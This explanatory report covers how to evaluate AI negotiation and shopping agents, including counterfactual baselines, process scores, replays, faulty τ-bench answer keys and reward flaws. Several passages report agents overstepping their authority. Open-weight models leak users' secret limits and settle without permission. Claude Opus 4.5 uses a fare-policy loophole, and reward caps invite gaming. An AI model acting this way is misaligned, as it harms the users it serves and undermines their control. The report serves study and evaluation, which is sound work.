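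Luck alone could produce a lead of this size. Suppose all five attempts are equally good, but the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 0.47 points above the mean, close to the actual lead. Having a different judge score the chosen attempt would remove most of this effect.

The reference isn't a strict upper bound either, because a sixth attempt might be better than all five. An agent may fall short of it because it conversed badly or because it had only one try.

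### How estate agents sell their own homes

Another approach is to compare what agents do for their clients with what they do for themselves. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared homes that US estate agents sold for clients with homes the agents owned. After allowing for recorded differences between the properties, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

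On a $300,000 home, 3.7% is $11,100. The weak incentive of commission, described earlier, explains this difference better than lack of skill does, because agents keep all of any price increase only on their own homes. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because estate agents handled both kinds of sale.

Some of the difference may have other causes. Agents might renovate their own homes in ways the data doesn't record, and some clients may have been happy to accept a lower price for a faster sale. Even if the whole 3.7% came from incentives, it would show only how much more agents got for their own homes than for their clients' homes. A better agent might have obtained a higher price for both.

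An AI agent's developer may earn more from some purchases than others. A grader could compare what the agent pays for the same product at shops that pay its developer a commission and at shops that don't. If the agent consistently pays more at the shops that pay commission, despite equally good offers elsewhere, that would suggest a conflict of interest.

### When nobody tries the alternative

Sometimes the only alternative available for comparison is a suggestion that was never tried. For example, one agent makes a purchase, another says it would have chosen a different shop, and nobody finds out how that purchase would have turned out. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies whether an observer can work out which of the two is better informed. Its main example is a government that makes decisions and an opposition that proposes alternatives.

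In the model, a decision-maker and an adviser repeatedly each choose an option. One of them knows everything the other knows, and more. The observer sees both choices, but only the result of the decision-maker's choice.

Suppose a familiar shop always gives the user a surplus of $20, while an unfamiliar one gives either $10 or $30. The following record adapts one of Babichenko's examples.

| Agent buys from | Adviser recommends | Number of purchases | Results |
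|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar shop | Familiar shop | 5 | $20 each time |
| Familiar shop | Unfamiliar shop | 5 | $20 each time |
| Unfamiliar shop | Unfamiliar shop | 5 | $30 four times, $10 once |

Either the adviser or the agent may be better informed. If the adviser is, the unfamiliar shop would have given an average of $26 in the five disputed cases, and the agent cost the user an average of $6 per case. If the agent is, that shop would have averaged only $18, and the agent saved the user an average of $2 per case. Both explanations predict the same choices and results, so a longer record wouldn't help tell them apart.

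This example assumes that both sides choose what they think is best. The observer can sometimes learn more if both are trying to win a test. Babichenko focuses on scoring tests, which award a fixed number of points for each combination of choices and result, then average the points over time.

One such test works if both sides choose at the same moment. With two options, the decision-maker gains points equal to the value of the result when the choices match and loses that many when they differ, so it tries to match the adviser while the adviser tries to avoid a match. A decision-maker that knows what the options are worth can vary its choices so that the adviser can't get ahead. One that knows less can't adjust when the values change, so a better-informed adviser eventually wins.

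The test is bad for the user, though. If one option is worth $9 and the other $1, the decision-maker's best strategy for winning is to choose the $9 option only 10% of the time, so the user gets $1.80 on average instead of $9. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half of the value the decision-maker could have achieved, and tossing a coin already guarantees half. More complicated tests can avoid most of this loss by testing only occasionally and rewarding good results the rest of the time.

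### Why the order of choices matters

A reviewer usually comments after the agent has acted. Babichenko proves that, in this case, no scoring test can always identify which side is better informed.

The second side can react to the first, so any scoring test that is fair to the first side must let the second secure a draw without knowing anything about the options. If a draw counts as a win for the second side, an ignorant reviewer can pass. If it counts as a win for the first, a better-informed reviewer can sometimes only draw, because its extra knowledge is about an option nobody tried. For example, a reviewer may know that the unfamiliar shop was better but be unable to prove it when the agent bought from the familiar one.

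The result doesn't rule out every test, and Babichenko leaves open what more complex ones could achieve. It also has an exception when one option has a known value and the adviser goes first. The test then counts only the rounds in which the agent takes the risky option, and penalizes the adviser for any regret its recommendation would have caused. A better-informed agent can win by taking the risky option when it knows the adviser is wrong.

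The simplest precaution for a grader with two shopping agents is to record the second agent's recommendation before it sees what the first one bought. It also helps to ask both agents for predictions about the purchase that actually happens. Suppose the first agent is about to check a shop and expects a price of $520, while the second expects $500. If the price is $480, their squared errors are 1,600 and 400. Over many purchases, the better-informed agent should have the smaller average error, and the grader doesn't need to know what the other shops would have charged.

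Another solution is to let the agents take turns buying and compare their average results. The grader should assign the purchases at random, since an agent that gets all the easy ones will look better than it is.

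## Finding out whether a result came from skill, luck or a specific mistake

Suppose the bicycle seller with the $60 limit opens at $70, and the agent accepts at once. The user would have paid up to $100, so the agent has captured 0.75 of the bargaining range, more than any model averaged in TERMS-Bench. But it got that score only because the seller opened low. If the next seller opens at $98, the same agent may well pay that.

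Another agent might get the same $70 by turning down an opening price of $120 and bargaining for six rounds, and it would receive the same outcome score. Lucky openings would average out over many sales, but a developer couldn't tell from the average what to fix.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) objects to scoring decisions by their results, because results depend partly on the outcomes of uncertain events. Such scoring is defensible only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker had enough information to learn the true odds. To look beyond the result, graders can compare the agent's steps with those of a careful agent, give the agent information it lacked, or replay the negotiation with one thing changed.

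### Comparing each step with a careful agent's

To separate skill from luck, Microsoft added a Due Diligence score to SocialReasoning-Bench, its test of agents that schedule meetings and haggle. At each decision, a fixed procedure called the reasonable-agent policy picks the action a competent advocate would take. The policy is to gather relevant information before acting, open with a position that favours the user, and concede only after exhausting better options. The Due Diligence score is the proportion of the agent's choices that match the policy's.

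Microsoft then sorts tasks into four groups, using a cutoff of 0.5 for both Due Diligence and Outcome Optimality, its score for the result.

| | Due Diligence below 0.5 | Due Diligence 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome (0.5 or above) | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor outcome (below 0.5) | Negligent | Ineffective |

The agent that accepted the $70 bicycle belongs in the lucky group. In Microsoft's own tasks, the counterparty's first proposal is never acceptable, so agents can't get lucky by accepting it, but they do get lucky later in the conversation.

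GPT-4.1 behaved differently across calendar tasks. In one, it proposed the user's favourite slot, refused a time that clashed with another meeting, and held out for the second-best slot. In another, it reached a reasonable result without proposing the favourite. In a third, it accepted the first proposal without checking the calendar and double-booked the user.

The groups are most informative in the marketplace, where all four models gave sellers nearly the whole bargaining range. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of those tasks, neither gathering information nor pushing for a better price. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in roughly 90%, which means they bargained diligently but still paid too much.

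These two failures call for different fixes. GPT-4.1 needed to check the facts and make counteroffers, which it could evidently do, since it was robust in 63% of calendar tasks. The other three models were already doing most of what the policy recommends, so telling them to try harder is less likely to help.

### Is the careful agent a good standard?

The reasonable-agent policy is itself a counterfactual baseline, and people can disagree about what a reasonable agent would do. The "ineffective" label is a good place to test that policy, because an agent can act diligently in several ways and still pay too much.

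The seller may have refused to go lower. The agents may have matched the policy on the easy steps but departed from it on the step that set the price. An agent that makes nine sensible choices and then accepts $98 scores 0.9, because every step counts equally. Or the policy may be a poor one for haggling, in which case following it closely wouldn't help.

Microsoft could narrow this down by having the policy play the buyer. If the policy also paid close to $100 for the bicycle, the models' poor prices would be due to a stubborn seller or a weak policy, and it would be unfair to call the models "ineffective". If the policy paid $75, the models' few departures from it must have raised the price a lot.

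A sensible rule can also lead to the wrong move. In the simplified bicycle sale, the buyer's best offer in the last round was $80, because an offer of $60 would probably have failed. A buyer who followed the rule of always trying the lower price before conceding would offer $60. A grader using that rule would therefore mark down an agent that offered $80.

Microsoft cautions that its scores ignore relationships. This limitation affects Due Diligence as well as outcomes, because an agent sometimes serves its user best by compromising. Suppose the user's boss asks for 4 pm and the agent agrees immediately, although the user slightly prefers 10 am. The agent could score badly on both process and outcome, which Microsoft's table labels negligent, even though the user might consider the agent tactful.

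This objection applies much more to bargaining than to gathering information. Hardly anyone would defend an agent that accepts a meeting without checking the calendar, no matter who requested the meeting. Microsoft's prompts already separate the two, and a grader could score them separately too. Disagreement about how hard an agent should bargain would then not affect its score for gathering information.

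Microsoft's software uses a language model to evaluate each task, by default the same model that plays the agents. Anyone running the test should choose a different model as the judge.

Human experts can help, depending on what they are asked. For *ClawTrack* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, experienced professionals scored 50 steps on four aspects of the process, and their scores agreed closely with the language-model judge's (correlation 0.912). Because the experts used the same scoring guides as the judge, this result shows that the judge applied the guides much as people would. Finding out whether the guides describe good work would require experts to judge the steps without them.

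Another check is whether runs with a better process also get better results. *AgentLens* (2026) compares coding agents' work with solutions whose process is known to be good, and looks for "Lucky Passes", runs that pass the tests despite a poor process. When one run passes and another fails, the passing run has the higher process score about 77% of the time. The link should be imperfect, because Lucky Passes succeed despite low process scores. It looks weak in Microsoft's marketplace, where three models were far more diligent than GPT-4.1 but got hardly better prices.

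Graders can also take the standard from theory instead of writing it by hand. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in supply-chain negotiations with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs consistently as it sees the other side's moves. The equilibrium gives reference values for when to agree and how to divide the gain. Comparing an agent's results with these values shows whether it created value, gave it to the counterparty or destroyed it through delay. However, an equilibrium strategy is only guaranteed to be the best response if the counterparty also plays the equilibrium, and real sellers may not.

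### Telling the agent what it didn't know

An agent can bargain badly because it misjudges the seller, or because it judges the seller correctly and still makes poor offers. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart in TERMS-Bench by giving agents more information and measuring how much better they did.

They compared four conditions. The table uses invented average gains for a bicycle buyer.

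| Condition | What the buyer knows about the seller | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Only the prices and messages | $18 |
| Correct odds | Also the correct odds for the seller's limit, urgency and stance | $20 |
| Revealed type | Also the seller's actual limit, urgency and stance | $27 |
| Oracle | The correct odds and the seller's rules, from which it calculates the best plan | $28 |

The same language model plays the buyer in the first three conditions, while the oracle is a program. Writing U for the average gain, the gap between the oracle and the base agent splits into three parts:

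U(oracle) − U(base) = [U(odds) − U(base)] + [U(revealed) − U(odds)] + [U(oracle) − U(revealed)]

Zhang and colleagues call these parts inference, uncertainty and control. With the invented numbers:

$28 − $18 = $2 + $7 + $1

The buyer fell $10 short of the oracle. Correcting its beliefs would gain $2, so inference accounts for 20% of the gap. Telling it the seller's exact limit, urgency and stance would gain another $7, so uncertainty accounts for 70%. The buyer would still fall $1 short, and control accounts for that remaining 10%.

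The comparison requires a counterparty that follows the same rules in every condition. The scripted counterparty in TERMS-Bench makes its random choices from a stored seed, so researchers can repeat any negotiation and change only what the agent knows.

The actual results differed greatly between models. Zhang and colleagues report most of the percentages below, and the rest follow because each row must add up to 100%.

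| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did almost as badly when it was given the exact terms the seller would accept. The three stronger models improved a great deal with the same information. GPT-4o-mini also earned only 22% of the oracle's result, compared with 66–76% for the others. Even Opus 4.6's 29% control share is a small loss by comparison, because it is a share of a much smaller gap.

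The oracle, like any real buyer, doesn't know the seller's exact limit, so the large uncertainty figures don't reflect bad luck. Uncertainty and control together make up the difference between the oracle and a model that has the same odds. That difference is 82% of the gap for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and 99% for Opus 4.7, so most of what these models lost came from choosing worse offers than the odds allowed. They bargained poorly when they had to weigh several possible limits, though they did well once they knew the actual one.

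The models received a summary of the odds, including the average limit and a likely range, while the oracle used the full distribution, so part of the difference could come from what the summary left out.

### Negative parts, and beating the oracle

Each part is the measured effect of a change, so it is negative when the change makes the result worse. GPT-4o-mini earned slightly less after receiving the correct odds, which is why its inference figure is −6%. For example, a model told that the seller's limit is probably about $72 might offer $72 immediately instead of starting at $50.

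A small inference figure can also mean that the model had already judged the seller well, that the information was of little use (as with counterparties that respond mostly to the agent's own recent offers), or that the model did not know how to use it. Belief errors help distinguish these explanations. Grok 4.20 estimated the counterparty's hidden type more accurately than any other model, but ranked only ninth of 13 in the share of the bargaining range it captured. The strong models' estimates also did not improve over ten rounds, although each round gave them new evidence.

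A negative control figure means that the model earned more than the oracle when it was told the counterparty's type. In the invented example, a buyer that earned $30 in the revealed condition would have a control figure of −$2. The buyer was told that the seller's limit is $60, while the oracle has to allow for the possibility that it is $80, so the buyer isn't necessarily the better negotiator.

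The oracle's calculations are also approximate. It uses only about 20 possible limits and five levels of urgency, so a model with the exact values can sometimes find a better price between the oracle's steps.

For the same reason, a model can have a control figure of zero without having used its information perfectly. Suppose an oracle that also knew the seller's limit would earn $34. The buyer that earned $27 would then be $7 short instead of $1. Adding this better-informed oracle would give a cleaner measure of how well a model acts on what it knows.

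### Replaying a negotiation with one change

Sometimes the grader already suspects a particular mistake. Suppose the agent told the seller, "My user can go up to $100," and then paid $100. The transcript doesn't show how much that sentence raised the price, because the seller might have held out for $100 anyway. The grader can find out by rerunning the negotiation without the sentence and keeping everything else the same.

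*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which makes such replays possible. Agents negotiate over refunds, medical bills, rent, used goods and other everyday matters against a counterparty that follows fixed rules. Unlike the counterparty in TERMS-Bench, this one responds to what the agent says. It concedes more when the agent shares relevant evidence, but if the agent reveals the user's limit, it offers exactly that amount and refuses to move.

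The benchmark's surplus score uses a stricter idea of what was achievable than the full bargaining range:

surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

Here v is the value of the agreement, r is the user's limit, and v* is the best value an agent could reach without breaching a duty to the user. No agreement or a deal at the limit scores 0, and a deal worth v* scores 1.

In one sample task, a hospital has billed the user $5,450. The agent may agree to pay $2,650 or less on its own authority. It must ask before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more. It must also ask before sharing the user's pay stubs. Suppose the lowest bill it could reach within these instructions is $2,100. Since lower is better here, a settlement of $2,850 scores:

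(3,600 − 2,850) / (3,600 − 2,100) = 0.5

If the user refused to share the pay stubs, the ceiling would stay at $2,100 even if sending them anyway would have cut the bill to $1,800. An honest agent therefore loses no points for passing up savings it could have got only by disobeying the user.

Liu wrote a careful rule-based agent that shares harmless evidence, asks permission when necessary and keeps the user's limit secret. It averaged a surplus of 0.70. Liu then added one sentence revealing the limit and left the rest of the agent's strategy unchanged. Every agreement was then exactly at the limit, and the surplus fell to 0.00. In the hospital example, that fall would mean paying $3,600 instead of $2,550.

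Language models also make this mistake without being told to. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the provider offered a credit of $140. The agent, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, asked for $165 but added that the user would complain to the state regulator unless the credit was at least $145, which was the user's limit. The provider gave $145.

Replays are exact for the rule-based agent because neither side acts randomly. A language model may answer differently each time, so Liu compared averages over 1,292 pairs of runs for each of two small models. In one run of each pair, the counterparty's copy of the agent's first message ended with an extra sentence stating the limit.

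| Model | Surplus without the added sentence | Surplus with it | Change when both runs reached a deal and the original kept the limit secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.32 |

The overall change is smaller than the change in the last column partly because the models had already revealed the limit in many of the original runs, so repeating it had little effect. The last column excludes those cases, but it also excludes negotiations in which the added sentence prevented a deal. Across all pairs, the sentence reduced the deal rate by 18 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen.

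These figures are close to a worst case for stating the limit outright, because Liu made the counterparty deliberately harsh. Today's language-model counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they have been told. However, the benchmark doesn't penalise an agent for revealing its limit indirectly, through the pattern of its offers.

### Good prices with a breach behind them

Liu also tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and recorded whether each agreement breached loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Accepting a deal beyond the user's limit breaches loyalty. Settling the hospital bill at $2,850 without asking breaches authority, even though the user might have approved. Revealing the limit or a forbidden personal fact breaches confidentiality.

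Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B to 96% for the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B. The tests didn't include the leading commercial models, which may do better.

In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the user still got terms better than the limit. A completion check would pass all of these deals, and a surplus score would give them credit. But a breach can harm the user later. If an agent sends a user's medical history to a landlord and gets a lower rent, the next landlord may use the same information against the user. In such cases, the process record matters even if the outcome was not due to luck.

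In 16 of the 17 models, the agent stated the user's secret limit more often than it broke it. A developer who saw only the prices might conclude that the agent understood its instructions and just haggled poorly.

### Changing the counterparty instead

A replay can also change what the agent faces. Liu ran each situation with a cooperative counterparty and again with counterparties that used pressure tactics. Comparing runs of the same situation cancels out differences in difficulty between situations. Low opening offers with slow concessions reduced the rate of faithful success, meaning the correct outcome without a breach, by 7 percentage points. Stonewalling reduced it by 9, while false claims of urgency made no measurable difference.

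The stonewalling result includes a specific mistake to correct. When a company claimed that its offer was final, the models asked for a supervisor or took the case further only 56% of the time, although they always had the option. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) uses the same approach for personal agents that act through a platform with its own interests. It found that the platform's requests for data and the user's consent rules affected the agents more than the platform's ranking of options did.

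The grader can also replay the bicycle task with the seller opening at $98 to test whether the $70 price was luck. If the agent accepts $98, the $70 was luck. If it bargains, it may have recognised $70 as a good price.

A grader that doesn't know which step went wrong can start the replay partway through. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) describes a training method, VinePPO, that estimates a step's value by sampling many continuations from it. Suppose the bicycle buyer gains an average of $24 in 20 continuations that start just before its third offer, and $13 in 20 that start just after. The offer cost the user about $11, with some uncertainty because runs vary. This is more useful than counting departures from a policy, because it estimates how much each mistake cost.

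### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the grader can rerun and what the grader knows about the counterparty. A grader who starts with a disappointing negotiation, or a suspiciously good one, could proceed as follows:

1. If only the transcript is available, compare the agent's steps with a policy written beforehand. Score information-gathering separately from bargaining, and allow for the user's relationship with the counterparty. Treat a departure from the policy as a possible mistake whose cost is unknown.
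2. If the agent can negotiate with the same simulated counterparty again, first repeat the run several times without changing anything. A result that varies from $65 to $95 on its own is weak evidence of either skill or error.
3. Replay the negotiation with each suspected mistake corrected, one at a time. Run both versions often enough for the difference in their averages to stand out from the chance variation found in step 2.
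4. If the agent does badly across many negotiations and no single step explains it, use the information test. This requires a counterparty with known rules, because the grader has to calculate the correct odds.
5. Choose the repair according to which information helped. If the correct odds raise the agent's results, it needs a better way of estimating the seller's limit. If only the exact limit helps, give it a tool that turns odds into offers. If even the exact limit makes little difference, as with GPT-4o-mini, try a stronger model.

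## How missing or faulty baselines distort benchmarks

Before repairing an agent, a developer should check whether the benchmark is at fault. A good agent can score badly because the reference solution is wrong, and a useless one can look good because there is no floor to compare its score with. Both happened in τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents that the company Sierra launched in 2024.

In τ-bench, an agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written company policy and changes records in a database. The grader compares the final database with the one the answer key would produce. Because the agent acts for the company, the company is its user and the customer is the counterparty.

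### Wrong answers in the key

Princeton's HAL leaderboard reports, in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task for Amazon and published corrections. These are some of the errors they found:

| Request | What the original key required | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a delayed flight | Send a $150 certificate | The policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, and the traveller wanted neither |
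| Exchange of a shop item | Swap it for the identical item | The policy requires a different version |
| Separate bookings for a group | Tickets for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson | The travellers were Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson |
| New flight with free baggage | No checked bags | Three free bags were equally acceptable |

An agent that handled any of the first three requests correctly would fail. On the fourth, two bookings were acceptable, but only one would pass.

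Cuadron and colleagues also found that the instructions in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks were too vague to have one right answer. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and only one counted as correct. They estimate that the dataset's faults limited airline scores to roughly 70% and retail scores to about 92%.

The corrections changed which model looked best on the airline tasks:

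| Model (all from 2025) | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last on the original version of the benchmark to first on the revised one. Its score rose by the equivalent of about 17 tasks, while only three tasks had separated the first and last models on the original. Wrong answer keys may not explain the whole rise, because Cuadron and colleagues also added detail to the instructions. Running the models with the old instructions and the new keys would show how much each change contributed.

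HAL used a quicker method and dropped the 24 faulty tasks. The highest accuracy on its list is 58.8% for all 50 tasks and 83.1% for the remaining 26, according to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of that increase could come from removing difficult tasks along with faulty ones. The test is also less precise, since each task now accounts for almost four percentage points of the score.

In March 2026, Sierra released a new version of τ-bench with corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks. In *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra credits outside audits, especially Amazon's, and suggestions from Anthropic for the corrections. Future AGI, a software company, counts more than 75 task fixes and notes that the 2024 files remain online with a warning that they have not been updated. A τ-bench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says which version produced it.

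### A better answer, or a broken policy?

Some disputed answers are harder to settle than a wrong name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, describes an airline task in which a distressed traveller wanted to postpone a basic economy flight by two days. The airline doesn't allow passengers to modify basic economy tickets, so the answer key listed refusal as the correct response. But the policy allowed any passenger to change cabin. Opus 4.5 worked out that it could upgrade the ticket first, which removed the restriction, and then change the flight.

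The grader marked this solution as a failure, but Anthropic calls it "insightful (and legitimate)" and says the benchmark didn't account for it. On this reading, the answer key omits a valid solution. The policy permitted each step, the traveller would pay for the upgrade, and a human employee might well have suggested the same thing.

The other reading is that the agent defeated the purpose of the rule. In its system card, a technical report on the model, Anthropic calls the upgrade a loophole and says the model's behavior conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. Sometimes the plan included downgrading the ticket again after changing the flight.

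The downgrade could matter a lot to the airline. Suppose the upgrade costs $60. If the agent stops after changing the flight, the airline has $60 more and a grateful customer. If the agent then downgrades the ticket and refunds the $60, the traveller gets free flexibility that the cheap fare was meant to exclude. A grader can't tell how bad this is without the airline's value function, which would have to weigh fares against goodwill. If the agent had been working for the traveller, the free change could have been the best outcome.

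Even careful readers disagree about this policy. Anthropic lists a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one. But Cuadron and colleagues, summarising the airline's rules for another task, describe this as the proper course when a basic economy ticket can't be modified.

When Anthropic stated that the policy was meant to prevent every route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests it had been following its reading of the text rather than ignoring the airline's wishes. Airlines that care about a rule's purpose should therefore state it, and so should benchmark designers before they mark an agent down.

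Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, including the loopholes and several other faults:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 led Opus 4.1 by seven points on the original tasks and trailed it by half a point on the corrected ones. Anthropic doesn't report how much of each rise came from the loopholes, and it advises against using the airline section to compare models.

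### Full marks for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports τ-bench results for an agent that returned only empty responses. That agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

The empty agent passed because some travellers ask for things the airline forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that says nothing has the same effect on the database. Errors in the answer keys made the problem worse. In three airline tasks, the original key contained no actions, although according to Cuadron and colleagues the agent should have cancelled a booking, moved a trip or bought a new ticket.

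Four of the 13 agents on HAL's list for the original 50 tasks score below 38%, but they may still be more useful than an agent that does nothing. Suppose 31 tasks require a change and 19 require a refusal. An agent that does nothing would score 38%, while one that gets 15 of the changes and two of the refusals right would score 34%. The second agent helps many travellers but also grants almost every forbidden request, so the airline would want to see the two results separately.

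A cruder solution is to rescale the scores so that the empty agent's 38% counts as 0 and 100% counts as 1. HAL's best score of 58.8% then becomes 0.34. But this assumes that a real agent refuses every forbidden request, as the empty agent does by accident. A better grader would also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the traveller why it couldn't help.

An agent that prints the entire database would pass a few other tasks (2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks), because the grader only checks whether certain text appears in the reply. A shopping test would have the same weakness if an agent could recommend 20 washing machines and the grader only checked that the best one was among them.

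Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist and applied it to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it, and seven had graders that could misjudge the result. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, so one agent's score there was 28 percentage points too low. A shopping benchmark that stores a real product's price will also go out of date when that price changes.

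### Counterparties that don't play their part

In a simulated negotiation, the baseline also depends on how the other side behaves. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (September 2026) shows how easily researchers can misjudge this. It tests two rules a platform might impose on hotel sellers. One stops them from asking about a buyer's budget, urgency or alternatives. The other lets them require only essential items, so extras such as breakfast or a view must be optional.

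The language model Qwen2.5 played both buyer and seller. The researchers measured the total gain to both sides, which is the booking's value to the buyer minus the seller's cost and the value of the buyer's outside option. In their first version, the two rules together seemed to help at every model size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Effect in the first version | Effect with the same offer form |
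|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 | +28.8 | +23.8 |

But the first version also changed how sellers made offers and how buyers chose. Sellers without rules offered one bundle, which the buyer had to take or leave. Sellers with rules filled in a different form, and the buyer's software picked the best combination of extras. When the researchers gave every seller the same form and every buyer the same way of choosing, most of the benefit disappeared. The only effect clearly different from zero was a negative one, for the middle-sized model.

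The researchers then repeated the four cases in which the largest model had shown the biggest benefits. The average benefit fell from 229 to 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. In one case the benefit fell from 270 to zero. The four cases had stood out in the single original run mostly because of lucky conversations, even though the researchers had set the model to vary its answers very little.

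To test whether the seller was really pursuing profit, they tried three sets of instructions:

| Seller's instructions | Average profit | Probing questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the rules | 25.8 | 0.17 |
| Act in your own interest | 57.5 | 0.17 |
| Push hard for profit | 33.8 | 0.83 |

The seller told to push hardest asked more questions about what the buyer could pay but earned less than the ordinary self-interested seller. There were only 18 conversations in total, so the difference could be chance and doesn't show that pushing for profit backfires. But the researchers can't assume that a seller bargains like a profit-seeking business just because its instructions tell it to.

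Finally, two scripts with exactly known behavior replaced the seller. One always made the most profitable offer, and the other forced buyers to take extras that cost more to provide than they were worth.

| Scripted seller | Effect of the rules on buyers | Effect on sellers | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

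The profit-maximising seller includes every extra worth more to the buyer than it costs to provide, then charges as much as the buyer will pay. This produces the largest possible combined gain for buyer and seller, so the rules can only move money between them or reduce that gain. The rules do prevent waste with the other seller. Whether they are good for the market therefore depends on which seller is more realistic.

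A grader who cares only about the buyer can ignore the last two columns but still needs a realistic seller. If the seller in the test hardly tries to profit, the buyer's agent will get prices that its user may never see elsewhere.

The study proposes four checks before anyone draws conclusions about a policy:

1. The seller responds to its incentives as the researchers assume.
2. Nothing differs between the conditions except the policy.
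3. The effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs.
4. The report includes completed deals and the gains to both sides.

By these standards, the first result is invalid and the later ones are inconclusive. These results don't show that the rules are useless. The study used one family of small models, and the outside options of 43 of its 60 invented buyers had negative value, which made those buyers unusually easy to sell to.

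Changing the counterparty may also explain why two Microsoft studies got very different results for GPT-4.1. In SocialReasoning-Bench, GPT-4.1 captured almost none of the bargaining range. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* reports a score of 0.804 for the same model in a marketplace adapted from that benchmark, where deals within the range were scored with the same formula. The first study used one model as the seller, while the second tested agents against three opponents. Other settings may also have differed.

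### When the score becomes a training reward

A faulty score does more damage when a developer trains an agent to maximise it. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (August 2026) introduces SocialRL, a method that rewards a model for the outcomes it gets in negotiations. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in six settings. For the two price negotiations, the copies first learned from example conversations.

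After each negotiation, the model received one reward between 0 and 1, based only on the outcome. For prices and meetings, the reward was the share of the available range that the model captured, as in SocialReasoning-Bench. In the other three settings, the reward rose most steeply around a reference deal that was fair and efficient. If the model failed to buy the product or book the meeting, the reward was 0.

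| What the model negotiated | Before training | After training in that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Division of books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 |
| Division of camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 |
| Price of second-hand goods | 0.318 | 0.583 |
| Terms of a job | 0.479 | 0.594 |
| Meeting time | 0.301 | 0.540 |
| Price in the adapted Microsoft marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 |

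After training, the model's average score matches GPT-5.1's, though GPT-5.5 scored 0.708. Nearly half of the total gain came from the marketplace, where the untrained model opened at 96% of its user's limit on average and revealed the limit or budget in 62% of opening messages. After training, it opened at 36% of the limit and almost never revealed it. These are real improvements in bargaining, even if the reward is flawed.

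The gains from training carried over mainly to similar negotiations. Training on second-hand goods raised the marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in the marketplace raised the second-hand score from 0.318 to 0.502. But marketplace training had almost no average effect across the other five settings. Training on meetings made the model worse at second-hand prices (0.318 to 0.167) and job terms (0.479 to 0.311).

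The researchers also trained a single copy in all six settings, one after another. Its average score was 0.627 when the order was chosen to preserve earlier gains and 0.562 when it was chosen to undo them. A developer therefore can't assume that a higher score in one setting means an agent has become a better negotiator.

Caps on the rewards could also mislead an agent. For second-hand goods, paying the buyer's target price or less earned a reward of 1. In one negotiation, the listing price was $275, the target was $209, and the trained model paid $190, which would have scored 1.29 without the cap. The extra $19 saved earned no reward, so training gave the model no incentive to negotiate below the target.

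The floor for meetings was a bigger problem, because failing to book scored zero, the same as booking the worst slot. An agent offered the worst slot could therefore refuse it without lowering its score. After training, the agent booked 74% of meetings, compared with 92% for a copy trained only in the marketplace.

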